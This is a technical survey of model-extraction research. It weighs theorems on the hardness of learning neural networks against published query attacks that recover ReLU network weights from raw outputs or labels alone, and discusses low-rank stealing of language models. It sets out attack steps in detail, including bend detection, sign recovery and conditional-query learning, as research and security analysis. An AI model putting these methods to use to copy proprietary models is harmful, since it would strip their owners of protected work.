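A pseudorandom generator turns a short random string, called the seed, into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random string. It is local if each output bit depends on a fixed number k of seed bits. In the version used here, which Oded Goldreich proposed in 2000, each output bit is the result of applying the same rule P to k seed bits at random positions. The positions are public and only the seed is secret.

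In the hard network, the seed is in the weights and the input encodes a list of k positions. The input has k slices of n coordinates, and each slice encodes one position by having exactly one coordinate below a threshold. A Gaussian number falls below this threshold with probability 1/n, so for n = 1,000 the threshold is about −3.09. The network outputs roughly 1 if P gives 0 on the seed bits at those positions, and 0 if P gives 1. Further neurons force the output to 0 if the input does not encode a valid list or if any coordinate is in a narrow band next to the threshold.

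The network tolerates noise because it has wide margins. Without noise, the neurons that decide the output each receive an input of either at most −1 or at least 2. With high probability, the noise changes these inputs by no more than 1/2, so they remain either at most −1/2 or at least 3/2, and the neurons that were off stay off.

The result shows that hardness does not depend on the exact values of the weights. Small noise also almost always makes the weight matrices non-degenerate, meaning that no direction in them nearly vanishes, so this common condition for easy learning is not enough at this depth. However, the hard networks are still built around a planted secret, which small noise does not remove. Daniely and colleagues point out that very large noise would amount to drawing the weights at random, and they leave open whether an efficient algorithm can learn random ReLU networks from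 Gaussian inputs.

The proof also requires a very accurate copy, with an average squared error of at most 1/n. Each slice of a Gaussian input contains exactly one low coordinate with probability about 1/e, so only about e^−k of inputs encode a valid list. When k = 5, this fraction is 0.7 percent, and the network outputs 0 on nearly all other inputs. A copy that always outputs 0 would then be right more than 99 percent of the time.

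An attacker who can choose inputs can break this construction too, though again the attack is not in the paper. A query can encode any list of k positions, with every coordinate far enough from the threshold that the noise doesn't matter. The attacker finds two lists with no position in common that give different answers, then turns one into the other by replacing one position at a time. At some step the answer changes, so the seed bits at the old and new positions differ. The attacker keeps the other k − 1 positions fixed and tries every remaining position in that slot. Each answer shows which of the two differing bits the bit at the tried position equals. After about n queries, the attacker has sorted all but k − 1 of the seed bits into two groups. At most 2^k seeds remain possible, and since k is a constant, checking them against further answers is easy.

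Daniely and colleagues also prove, under the same assumption, that networks with a single hidden layer and a ReLU on the output are still hard to learn from samples when both the weights and the inputs are noisy. The inputs are strings of random bits with Gaussian noise added.

### Deep random networks

Both of these constructions are shallow. For deep networks, theorists have proved hardness with random weights and non-adversarial inputs, but only against statistical-query learners, which receive averages over the input distribution. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (Das et al., 2019) shows that these learners cannot efficiently learn random networks whose neurons output only the sign of their sum if the depth grows faster than log n.

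Deep random networks are hard to learn because each random layer makes its inputs less correlated. In a very wide layer of sign neurons, two inputs with correlation ρ produce outputs with correlation (2/π) arcsin ρ. A correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.33 after one layer, 0.22 after two and about 0.006 after ten. Deep in the network, even fairly similar inputs lead to nearly unrelated outputs, so a learner can infer almost nothing about one output from the other. In experiments, Das and colleagues found that random networks were learnable at low depths but much less so as depth increased.

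*A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (Agarwal et al., 2020) extended the bound to ReLU and other common neurons. It showed that a randomly initialised network is hard to learn with constant probability, and that the number of statistical queries must grow exponentially with depth.

These theorems have the most natural weights of any in this area, but there are two reasons to doubt that they protect trained models. First, training usually removes the scrambling. A classifier that gave unrelated labels to two similar photographs of the same dog would be useless. Second, the theorems cover only a restricted type of learner. Chen and colleagues class them as *correlational* statistical-query bounds, in which the learner can only request averages of the label multiplied by some function of the input. A hidden parity also defeats such learners, yet an attacker who chooses inputs can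 read it off one bit at a time. The theorems don't address an attacker who chooses inputs, so deep random networks may still be harder to extract than parities.

### Weights and data that make learning easy

One positive result for networks with one hidden layer does apply to attackers. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* (Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan, 2021) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that learns such networks from Gaussian samples if they have an ordinary output and their weight vectors are robustly linearly independent. The algorithm recovers all the weights and constants to any desired accuracy, unless some constants are very large.

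The algorithm multiplies the network's outputs by certain polynomials in the inputs, called Hermite polynomials, and averages the results. For polynomials of degree k, the averages form a k-dimensional table of numbers equal to

a₁ g_k(b₁) w₁^⊗k + … + a_m g_k(b_m) w_m^⊗k

Here a_i is the neuron's output weight, b_i is its constant, and w_i^⊗k is the table of all products of k entries of w_i. For k of 3 or more, such a table can usually be split into terms of this form in only one way, so splitting it reveals the weight vectors. However, a neuron disappears from the table when g_k(b_i) is zero, which happens for k = 4 if its constant is exactly 1 or −1. Awasthi and colleagues therefore split tables for several values of k, so that every neuron with a moderate constant appears in at least one. A neuron with a very large positive constant is almost always on and acts like a linear function,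 while one with a very large negative constant is almost never on. The algorithm can't identify such neurons individually, so it fits a linear function to their combined effect.

Small random noise on the weights makes the conditions even easier to meet. The algorithm can then handle more neurons than inputs, up to any fixed power of the number of inputs.

An attacker with query access can run this algorithm by drawing Gaussian inputs and querying the model on them. Positive results for learning from samples therefore carry over to queries, although hardness results do not. But this positive result covers only networks with one hidden layer and no ReLU on the output. As of 2023, Daniely and colleagues knew of no result for non-degenerate weights and Gaussian inputs that settled the case of one hidden layer with a ReLU on the output, or of two hidden layers without one.

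Real inputs are not Gaussian, and they may have structure that makes learning easier. Many researchers believe that photographs and similar data lie on or near a *manifold*, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Kiani, Wang and Weber, 2024) examines whether this structure is enough to make networks with natural inputs learnable.

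Kiani and colleagues found that learning can be hard even when the inputs lie on a one-dimensional curve with limited curvature. Such a curve can pass through exponentially many corners of a high-dimensional cube, and a network with one hidden layer can compute a parity of the coordinates of each corner the curve reaches. Statistical-query learners need exponentially many queries to learn this network. They also give a version of the result based on pseudorandom functions, which covers all efficient learners that see only samples.

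If the surface is small enough for a polynomial number of samples to cover it closely, learning is easy and requires no knowledge of the architecture. The learner stores the samples and answers each new input with the output of the nearest stored one. This works because nearby inputs produce similar outputs in a network of fixed depth with weights of limited size.

Kiani and colleagues tested both cases by training networks. With inputs on a ten-dimensional sphere, 1,000 training examples were enough to reach low error, no matter how many dimensions the surrounding space had. With inputs on a winding curve, training succeeded only when the surrounding space had few dimensions.

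The number of samples needed to cover a surface grows exponentially with its dimension. For MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, Kiani and colleagues estimated 66 to 120 dimensions, depending on the digit. Splitting each of 66 dimensions in half gives 2^66 cells, or about 7 × 10^19, which is too many to sample each one. For images of clothing, the estimates went as high as 596. Kiani and colleagues think real data probably fall between their easy and hard cases, where neither theorem applies. In practice, trained networks perform far better than they would by storing examples, so these large numbers are no evidence that real models are hard to copy.

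### Reductions from the worst case to the average

Cryptographers can derive average-case hardness from worst-case hardness with a worst-case-to-average-case reduction, which turns any instance of a problem into one or more random instances. An algorithm that solves a reasonable share of random instances can then be used to solve every instance, so if some instances are hard, random ones must be hard too. The knapsack cipher had no such reduction.

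Learning with Errors, in which an observer tries to find a secret w from noisy values of w·x modulo q, shows how a reduction can work. Let q = 11 and w = (3, 7). For x = (2, 5), w·x is 41, or 8 modulo 11, and an error of 1 makes it 9. The observer picks a random vector w′, say (9, 6), and adds w′·x to this value. Since w′·x is 48, or 4 modulo 11, the result is 13, or 2 modulo 11. The secret w + w′, which is (1, 2) modulo 11, would give the same value, since (1, 2)·(2, 5) is 12, or 1 modulo 11, and the error adds 1.

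Adding a uniformly random vector w′ to w modulo q gives a new secret that is uniformly random, whatever w was. If an algorithm finds the new secret, the observer can subtract w′ to recover w. Therefore, no secret is harder to find than a typical one.

In 2005 Oded Regev showed that an efficient algorithm for random instances of Learning with Errors would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximate versions of certain lattice problems in the worst case, meaning on *every* lattice. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors, and the problems involve finding short vectors in it or estimating how short they are.

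The same trick fails for neural networks. If an attacker adds the outputs of a random network g to those of a target f*, the sum is the output of a larger network. But that network still contains the neurons of f* with their original weights, so it is not random, and an algorithm for random networks might fail on it. Daniely and Vardi's random factors hide the original weights, but they distort the inputs and act only on the first layer.

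A reduction for trained networks would also have to turn a network from some hard class into one that looks as if it was trained on real data, without knowing the hard network's weights. A limited search of the literature found no such reduction.

Reductions from lattice problems can show that neural networks are hard to learn, but they do so by planting a secret key in the network. In *Information Loss Is All You Need*, Qian (2026) constructs a keyed function that multiplies its input by a secret vector modulo q, rounds the results, and adds them up modulo q. Qian proves that this is a *weak* pseudorandom function, meaning that its outputs on random inputs look random, assuming that the lattice problems are hard for quantum computers in the worst case. A ReLU network with two hidden layers can compute the function on a grid of whole numbers, with the first layer doing the rounding and the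 second reducing the sum modulo q. It follows that no efficient learner, even a quantum one, can learn all such networks from random examples with an average squared error of 1/100.

Chen and colleagues had already proved hardness for two hidden layers, assuming that Learning with Rounding is hard. However, one of the standard proofs connecting that problem to Learning with Errors requires the designer to set the parameters according to how many examples the attacker will see. Qian's parameters work for any polynomial number of examples.

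If the proof is right, this is the strongest foundation available for such shallow networks. The preprint is long and very recent, so researchers will need time to check it. Qian discloses using ChatGPT to help develop the algorithm and draft proofs. A computer-checked version covers only one theorem, and Qian has not compared its internal steps with those in the paper.

Even if the theorem is right, an owner can learn little from it about a trained model. The hardness is on average over keys within a fixed structure, and it covers only random examples. For a secret of 128 numbers, the published parameters make q about 10^140 and give each input to the network more than 10^340 coordinates. Qian says that these parameters are conservative and that a finer analysis could probably reduce them, but for now the theorem has no consequences for any network small enough to build.

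### Average-case hardness under query access

The theorems differ in who controls the weights and the inputs, and in what the learner may do:

| Source | Weights | Inputs | Access | Hidden layers | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Vardi | random | adversary, knowing the weights | samples | 1, clipped output | hard | random K-SAT |
| Daniely and colleagues | adversary, then noise | Gaussian | samples | 2, ReLU output | hard | local generators |
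| Daniely and colleagues | adversary, then noise | random bits plus noise | samples | 1, ReLU output | hard | local generators |
| Das and colleagues | random | random | statistical queries | more than order log n | hard | none |
| Agarwal and colleagues | random | random | statistical queries | more than order log n | hard | none |
| Kiani and colleagues | adversary | winding curve | statistical queries | 1 | hard | none |
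| Qian | random key, fixed structure | uniform on a grid | samples | 2 | hard | worst-case lattice problems |
| Awasthi and colleagues | adversary, but independent | Gaussian | samples | 1 | learnable | none |
| Kiani and colleagues | adversary, limited size | surface that samples can cover | samples | any fixed number | learnable | none |

None of the hardness results in the table allows the learner to choose inputs. The theorem of Chen and colleagues does, but it applies only to networks built around the key of a pseudorandom function. An owner would want a theorem showing that random networks of some realistic depth are hard on average to learn, even with query access, but a limited search found none.

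Random networks with several hidden layers might still be hard to copy through queries. The calculation with gradients and signs above works for a single hidden layer, where every critical point reveals a weight vector directly. In a deeper network, the change in slope at a critical point also depends on the layers before and after the neuron that switched. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless extracted trained networks with more than one hidden layer, so depth alone does not stop such attacks.

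Proving average-case hardness against queries is also at least as difficult as proving it against samples, since a learner with queries can draw its own samples. For random ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs, Daniely and colleagues still listed proving hardness against samples as an open problem in 2023.

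## Recovering the exact weights of trained networks by queries

Nobody has proved that ordinary deep ReLU networks are hard to copy through queries, and cryptographers have been recovering their weights. Some polynomial-time algorithms provably learn shallow networks. Chen, Klivans and Meka published one for networks with one hidden layer in 2021. In 2023, Daniely and Granot published one that exactly recovers these networks and a large class of networks with two hidden layers, provided that the weights contain no unlikely coincidences. The attacks on deeper networks have no such proofs, so the evidence that they work is experimental.

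### How a bend in the output reveals a neuron

Along a straight line through the input space, the output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, with a bend wherever a neuron switches on or off. To find a bend, the attacker measures the output and its slope near both ends of an interval. Suppose the output at position t is 1 + 2t near the left end and 4 − t near the right end. The lines meet at t = 1, where both equal 3. If the network also outputs 3 at t = 1, the interval almost certainly contains just one bend, located at that point. Otherwise the attacker halves the interval and tries again.

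At a critical point x, the attacker measures how sharply the output bends in some direction Δ, using a small step ε:

[f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x)] / ε = g |w·Δ|

Here w is the weight vector of the neuron that switches, and g is a number that depends on the layers between that neuron and the output. No other neuron switches during such a small step, so the other neurons' contributions cancel.

Suppose w = (2, −3) and g = 0.5. The bend is 1 along the first axis and 1.5 along the second, so the sizes of the two weights are in the ratio 2 to 3. Along the diagonal (1, 1) the bend is 0.5. It would be 2.5 if the weights had the same sign, so they have opposite signs. The attacker now knows that w is a positive or negative multiple of (2, −3).

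For a network with 784 inputs, these measurements take about 3,100 queries per critical point. If random lines hit each of 128 neurons equally often, the attacker has to examine about 700 critical points to find every neuron. The total is about 2.2 million queries, the same order of magnitude as the three million that Carlini and colleagues used on a network of this shape.

### The sign and the next layer

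If the attacker recovers a neuron's weights multiplied by a positive constant, the next layer's weights can compensate, but a negative constant makes the neuron active exactly where the original is inactive. The attacker has to correct the sign before recovering the next layer's weights, because that step requires knowing the current layer's outputs.

In the first layer this is usually easy. With 784 inputs and 128 neurons, the attacker can normally find a direction that changes the sum of one neuron and leaves the other 127 sums unchanged. From a critical point of that neuron, a step in this direction changes the output if it turns the neuron on and has no effect if it turns the neuron off.

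Deeper in the network the attacker loses this control, because some of the earlier neurons are off and block certain directions. The attack by Carlini and colleagues then has to try every combination of signs, which is 2^256 for a layer of 256 neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with a statistical test called neuron wiggling. The attacker picks a small change to the input that affects the target neuron much more than the others, then applies it in both directions from a critical point. The output tends to change more on the side where the neuron is on, because the ReLU blocks its contribution on the other side. Some critical points give the wrong answer, so the attacker combines the results from many of them. In the experiments, 200 were enough for every layer except the last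 hidden one, where the attacker solves a system of linear equations instead.

Once the attacker knows a layer, they can calculate its output for any input and treat the next layer like the first. The bend is now g |w·FΔ|, where F is the linear map from the input to the known layer's output near x. A neuron in the known layer that is off at x has a row of zeros in F, so x gives no information about the weight connecting it to the target neuron. The attacker therefore has to combine several critical points of the same target neuron, each with different earlier neurons on.

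The attacker must also work out which critical points belong to the current layer. If several points belong to the same neuron in this layer, they all give the same weight vector, up to scale and missing entries. Points from neurons in later layers generally give vectors that don't match, because the linear map computed by the layers in between changes from point to point.

### The conditions the attacks rely on

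For this to work, every neuron has to switch at an input the attacker can find, and the switch has to bend the output, which it does not do if g is zero. Neurons also have to switch one at a time, and the linear equations for the weights must have a unique solution.

Training usually produces networks that meet these conditions, because it starts from random real numbers and adjusts them by amounts that depend on the data. Two neurons are then very unlikely to switch at exactly the same inputs. A system of equations would lack a unique solution if its determinant were exactly zero, but Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that the slightest change to the entries would fix that. These are good reasons to expect the attacks to work on ordinary networks, but they aren't a proof.

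The networks in the hardness proofs violate the conditions by design. In the lifted networks, g is zero wherever a neuron that encodes the key switches on or off. In the box networks, an attacker searching along random lines will almost never find a bend.

An older hardness result, by Blum and Rivest, is that it is NP-complete to decide whether some three-neuron network fits a given list of inputs and outputs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues point out that somebody else chooses the list in this problem, whereas an attacker with query access chooses the inputs.

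### Attacks that see the raw output

Carlini and colleagues extracted the network of 100,480 parameters in under an hour, but it has only one hidden layer, so it is no deeper than the networks that the proven algorithms cover. The copy's output was never off by more than about 2^−25, or 3 parts in 100 million. The deepest network they extracted had three hidden layers but only 1,110 parameters. Extracting it took 2^17.8 queries (about 230,000), with a worst-case error of 2^−23.4.

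The attack by Carlini and colleagues was a large improvement on earlier ones. On a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, it needed about 140,000 queries, while a method by Rolnick and Kording failed in ten attempts with 2^25 (about 34 million).

Canales-Martínez and colleagues then attacked a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The attack took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer, but it recovered only the 2,048 signs. For the rest of the weights, they rely on the 2020 method, which nobody had shown to work at that depth. The result removes the exponential search, but it isn't a complete extraction of the network.

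In 2024 Foerster and colleagues combined the two steps into a full attack on networks with at most 100 neurons in two hidden layers. They found that the attack spent most of its time recovering the weights rather than the signs. According to *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026), Liu and others have since shown that a complete attack is feasible on deeper trained networks, but it leaves some weights unrecovered, particularly in the later layers. This happens when an earlier neuron is off at all of the target neuron's critical points, the inputs where the target switches. The weight between the two neurons then cannot be recovered from those points, even though both may be on together at other inputs.

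All of these attackers know how many layers the network has and how wide each one is. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed that attackers who see the raw output don't need this knowledge. Their attacker guesses that a layer has one neuron, runs part of the attack, and increases the guess by one until the results fit. If the guess is too high, the recovered weight vectors in the next layer end in a run of zeros, one for each surplus neuron. If the guess is too low, the sign test fails, because a step in one of two opposite directions should leave the output unchanged and neither does. Shen and colleagues report complete attacks on a range of fully connected networks, including some with layers wider than their input, so hiding the architecture is poor protection for such networks.

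There is less evidence that the attack works on other kinds of network. Canales-Martínez and colleagues argue that it works on convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, because a convolution can be written as an ordinary layer with many repeated and zero weights. This equivalence is mathematically correct, but random initialisation normally rules out repeated weights, so experiments are needed to check that they don't break the attack. The researchers also expect the attack to work for "leaky" ReLUs, which multiply negative sums by a small number instead of replacing them with zero. It would not work for smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which have no critical points.

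### Attacks that see only the winning class

Many interfaces return a label such as "dog" or "car" without scores. An attacker with this hard-label access can find the decision boundary, where the label changes, but can't tell when they cross an ordinary critical point, because the label is the same on both sides.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, showed that the shape of the decision boundary is enough to extract the network. The boundary is flat as long as no neuron switches, and it usually changes direction when one does. The attacker finds a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between an input labelled "dog" and one labelled "car", then moves along the boundary until it bends. This bend is called an intersection point because the decision boundary meets a neuron's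 switching boundary there.

With three inputs, the decision boundary looks like a folded sheet of paper, and the points at which a first-layer neuron switches on or off form a plane. The sheet has a straight fold where it crosses that plane. The attacker needs two different folds made by the same neuron to determine the plane, because a single fold lies in many planes. The direction perpendicular to the plane gives the neuron's weights up to scale. For deeper layers, the attacker first passes the folds through the layers already recovered.

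The original test for the sign takes more work. From an intersection point, the attacker walks along the decision boundary in two opposite directions and measures how far they get before a neuron in a later layer switches. The walk tends to be shorter on the side where the target neuron is active. This comparison is often wrong, so the attacker has to repeat it at 100 to 1,000 points per neuron.

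An earlier hard-label attack took exponential time and could handle at most four neurons. The 2024 paper reports extracting all 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 network with 832 neurons in four hidden layers. But Ito and colleagues point out that the sign step on this trained network was a white-box implementation. It calculated the directions of the decision boundary from the true weights and detected switches by looking inside the network, neither of which a customer can do.

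A later version of the 2024 paper includes a complete black-box attack, but on an artificial network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. The network's weight vectors are at right angles, and its constants make each neuron active for about half of the sampled inputs. Ito and colleagues argue that both choices make the signs much easier to find. So for two years after the first claim, nobody extracted a trained deep network from labels alone.

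### Is hard-label extraction really polynomial?

In the earlier paper *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) questioned the claim that the number of queries grows only polynomially. The attack finds intersection points by drawing random inputs and needs at least two for each neuron, so it can succeed only if every neuron is on for a reasonable share of inputs and off for a reasonable share. If a neuron is off for only one input in a million, two random inputs fall on opposite sides of its boundary with a probability of about two in a million. When Ito and colleagues collected a million intersection points from trained networks, they found that each neuron's share of the points was roughly proportional to this probability.

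Ito and colleagues had trained these networks, which had 19 hidden layers of 256 neurons, on MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). In each layer, they looked for the neuron most rarely on and the neuron most rarely off. The probabilities of these rare states both fell exponentially with depth, so the number of random inputs needed to see these neurons switch grew exponentially.

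A plausible explanation is that ReLU outputs are never negative, which makes different inputs more alike as they pass through the network. In very wide random layers without constants, two inputs with a correlation of 0 have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.87 after ten. (Sign neurons have the opposite effect, as in the theorem on deep random networks.) A neuron deep in the network therefore gets a similar sum for every input, and if that sum is well above zero, the neuron is almost never off.

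Neurons that are always off contribute nothing and can be ignored, but the next layer uses the output of neurons that are always on. Ito and colleagues left out one always-on neuron in the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth layer. The error fell at first as they used more intersection points, then levelled off. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker can't choose the network's width.

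They also found a partial solution, which they call cross-layer extraction. If a neuron is always on, its ReLU has no effect, so its output is just a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes 2a + 3p, where p = 5u − v is the always-on neuron's output. The total is 2a + 15u − 3v. The attacker can recover these combined weights from the next layer's intersection points without seeing the always-on neuron switch. In tests on networks with 1, 2 and 13 such neurons in the fourth layer, the method recovered their combined contribution almost exactly.

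The copy is correct on any input for which the always-on neurons stay on and the dead ones stay off. If there are n always-on neurons and m dead ones, and each does otherwise on at most a share ε of inputs, the copy is correct on at least a share 1 − (n + m)ε of inputs. With 20 such neurons in total and an ε of one in a billion, it would be wrong on at most one input in 50 million.

The objection is therefore strong against the claim that the attack recovers every network *exactly* in polynomial time, but it is a much weaker reason to think that models are safe. The neurons that take exponentially many random inputs to find are also the ones whose switching almost never matters for a random input. A difference that shows up once in 50 million inputs gives the model's owner little protection, unless those inputs are the ones that matter.

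It's also unclear how common always-on neurons are in practice. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found them only just after random initialisation and never after training, though their network had eight hidden layers instead of 19. Ito and colleagues trained their 19-layer networks at a very low learning rate, so the weights may have stayed fairly close to their random starting values. Their experiment also measures only what happens when the attacker draws inputs at random, so it doesn't show that a cleverer search would need exponentially many queries.

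In September 2026, the same three researchers published the first complete black-box attack on trained deep networks that uses only labels. Its main advance is a test for the sign that needs no extra queries. At each intersection point, the attacker already knows the direction of the decision boundary on both sides. The neuron's weights contribute to this direction only on the side where the neuron is active. The attacker measures how closely each direction aligns with the neuron's weights, after correcting for distortion by the earlier layers and for similar neurons in the same layer. Over many points, the alignment is stronger on the side where the neuron is active.

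Ito and colleagues compared the two tests on an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, using 50 intersection points per neuron. The new test got 506 of 510 signs right, while the old one got 337. Both tests used noise-free data from earlier steps, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

The complete attack was on much smaller networks, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. It recovered every neuron except those that were on for at most 1 percent of random inputs. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5 to 100 percent of 100,000 random Gaussian inputs, which look like noise. Agreement could be different on real images, because a neuron that is almost always off for noise could be on for a picture of a digit.

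The attack took 2^32.3 queries (about 5 billion) for four hidden layers and 2^36.6 (about 106 billion) for six. These results leave open whether hard-label extraction is polynomial. Ito and colleagues found no always-on neurons in these networks, so they did not have to deal with the obstacle they had described in 2025. We also can't infer from the twentyfold increase how the number of queries grows with depth, because they chose to collect 20,000 intersection points for the shallower networks and 400,000 for the deeper ones, and each point took about 265,000 queries in both cases. Testing whether extraction is polynomial would require running the complete attack on networks of many different depths, including some with always-on neurons.

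### How far this is from deployed models

The main results so far are:

| Source | Hidden layers | Parameters | Attacker sees | Effort | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | 1 | 100,480 | raw output | 2^21.5 queries, under an hour | all weights |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | 3 | 1,110 | raw output | 2^17.8 queries | all weights |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2023 | 8 | 1.2 million | raw output | 32 minutes on 256 cores | signs only |
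| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | 4 | 935,370 | label | multi-core server with GPUs | all weights, but with inside access for the signs |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | 6 | 14,090 | label | 2^36.6 queries | all except dead and almost-dead neurons |

The largest network in the table that anyone has extracted completely without inside access has about 100,000 parameters. By comparison, ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier from 2015, has about 25 million, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion.

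An attacker who sees only labels needs far more queries. The 2020 attack on the digit network used about 30 queries per parameter, while the hard-label attack on six hidden layers used 7.5 million per parameter. At 1,000 queries a second, the hard-label attack would take more than three years. The number of queries needed for each intersection point also grows with the number of inputs, because the attacker has to measure the direction of the boundary one coordinate at a time. MNIST images have 784 pixels, but ResNet-50 takes 150,528 numbers as input. With the same number of queries per input, a single intersection point would take about 50 million queries.

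The attacks also need very precise numbers. Those on raw outputs assume 64-bit arithmetic, whereas companies commonly run large models in 16 bits or fewer. In the standard 16-bit format, numbers between 1 and 2 are spaced about 0.001 apart, so rounding can hide the small bends the attacker is looking for. Taking bigger steps between queries makes the bends larger but is more likely to cross the boundary of a second neuron. Restricted inputs cause a similar problem, since an attacker who has to submit ordinary 8-bit images can't change a pixel by less than 1/255 of its range.

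Errors also build up from layer to layer, because the attacker uses each layer's recovered weights to analyse the next. In their 2025 paper, Ito and colleagues called both their own attack and the one they criticised "entirely theoretical", because both assume that the attacker can locate intersection points without noise. Their 2026 attack works despite real numerical errors, but only on small networks running at high precision.

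The architecture is a more fundamental obstacle. In 2020 Carlini and colleagues wrote that every state-of-the-art model used ReLUs or similar functions with sharp bends, and that this was the only assumption essential to their attack. Most large language models now use smooth functions, which have no such bends. They also use attention, which multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, so the output isn't made of flat pieces. Their customers send text rather than arbitrary real numbers. These attacks therefore can't recover the weights of such a model even in principle, although other attacks have recovered part of some language models by exploiting the low rank of the output layer.

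An owner can reasonably conclude that the methods described here cannot extract the exact weights of a large deployed model. But no one has proved that obstacles such as 16-bit rounding or smooth functions would stop a different attack. The sign problem shows the risk of judging security by the best known attack. Solving it seemed to require 2^256 steps per layer in 2020, but three years later it took about half an hour for eight layers.

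Hardness proofs don't predict how difficult extraction is in practice. The strongest hardness theorem for learning with queries applies to networks with six hidden layers, if the Diffie-Hellman assumption holds. In 2026, Ito and colleagues extracted trained networks of the same depth from labels alone. The results are compatible because the trained networks, unlike the hard ones in the theorem, have no secret key in their weights.

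## Low-rank structure in language models

The attacks on ReLU networks rely on points where the slope of the output changes abruptly, and most large language models have no such points. But an attacker may be able to exploit a different regularity, that the answers to some prompts determine the answers to others. If this regularity is strong enough, an efficient algorithm provably learns the model through queries, whatever its architecture.

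### The rank of a language model

A language model reads a text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a longer text gives the probability of any continuation. The whole model therefore amounts to a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each continuation. Here is a small invented piece of one:

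| Prefix | "sat" | "ran" | "slept" | "barked" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| The dog | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The pet | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The third row is the average of the first two. The rank of a table is the smallest number of rows that produce all the others by scaling and adding, so this table has rank 2. An attacker who knows the rank and has the first two rows needs only two cells of the third. If the third row is a times the first plus b times the second, the cells for "sat" and "ran" give 0.5a + 0.1b = 0.3 and 0.1a + 0.3b = 0.2. So a and b are both 0.5, and the attacker can calculate the other two cells.

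With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^94 prefixes of 20 tokens, so nobody could write down the full table. But if its rank were 1,000, every other row would be a linear combination of 1,000 well-chosen rows. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, consider models that generate texts of T tokens. Splitting the texts at each possible position gives a table of prefixes and continuations, and the rank of the model is the highest rank among these tables. For example, a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between S hidden states and emits a token at each step, has rank at most S, because every row of each table is a mixture of S rows, one for each state.

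### What low rank rules out

A language model can contain the hard functions from the query theorem. Suppose a model writes 128 random bits and then the value of a keyed pseudorandom function on those bits. Anyone who could copy the model well could predict the function without the key.

Such a model cannot have low rank. If the prefix is the first 64 bits and the continuation is the other 64 bits followed by a 1, each cell of the table is either zero or 2^−64, depending on the value of the function. A codebreaker could pick 1,000 prefixes and 1,000 continuations and calculate the rank of that piece of the table. If coin tosses had decided the cells, the rank would almost certainly be 1,000. If the function's whole table had rank 500, the piece's rank could be at most 500, and the codebreaker could distinguish the function from coin tosses, which no efficient test can do.

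A low-rank model can still produce a noisy parity, though. In a noisy parity, the model writes random bits, then the parity of a secret subset of them, flipped with a probability of, say, 10 percent. The noise makes Gaussian elimination fail, and cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can find the subset from random examples. Yet this model has rank 2. The only thing about a prefix that affects the continuation is whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s from the subset, so the table has at most two different rows.

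A low-rank model can therefore be hard to learn from samples of its text. Queries remove the difficulty in this example, because the attacker can request the last bit many times after the same prefix and take the majority. Without the noise, the attacker can recover the secret subset one bit at a time.

### The theorem of Liu and Moitra

Liu and Moitra proved that *conditional queries* are enough to learn every low-rank model. In each query, the learner picks any prefix and receives a random continuation. This is a modest requirement, since the learner needs no probabilities. An ordinary text interface provides something similar if customers can write the beginning of the model's response.

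For a model of rank S with O possible tokens and texts of length T, the learner's number of queries and running time are polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η. With probability at least 1 − η, it produces a copy whose total variation distance from the target is at most η, so no event differs in probability by more than η. The copy can generate any amount of text without further queries. Kakade, Krishnamurthy, Mahajan and Zhang introduced this kind of access and gave an algorithm for low-rank models that satisfy an extra condition, which Liu and Moitra later removed.

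At each position in the text, the learner samples prefixes from the target and keeps at most S of them. It chooses them so that a linear combination of their rows, with bounded coefficients, approximates the row of almost any prefix the target is likely to generate. The rows are exponentially long, so the learner stores only a sample of the columns. It draws this sample from a mixture of the rows it is comparing, so that continuations common in any of them are well represented.

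To generate text, the copy represents the current prefix as a weighted combination of stored prefixes. After each new token, it must rewrite the extended combination using the stored prefixes for the next position. Small errors in this step could compound. If every step doubled the error, it would grow by a factor of 2^100 over 100 tokens.

Liu and Moitra prevent this by choosing the new weights to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The allowed combinations form a convex set, and moving to the closest point in the set, as measured by KL divergence, never increases the divergence from any distribution in the set. The true distribution is in the set or very close to it, so each step adds a small error instead of multiplying the earlier ones.

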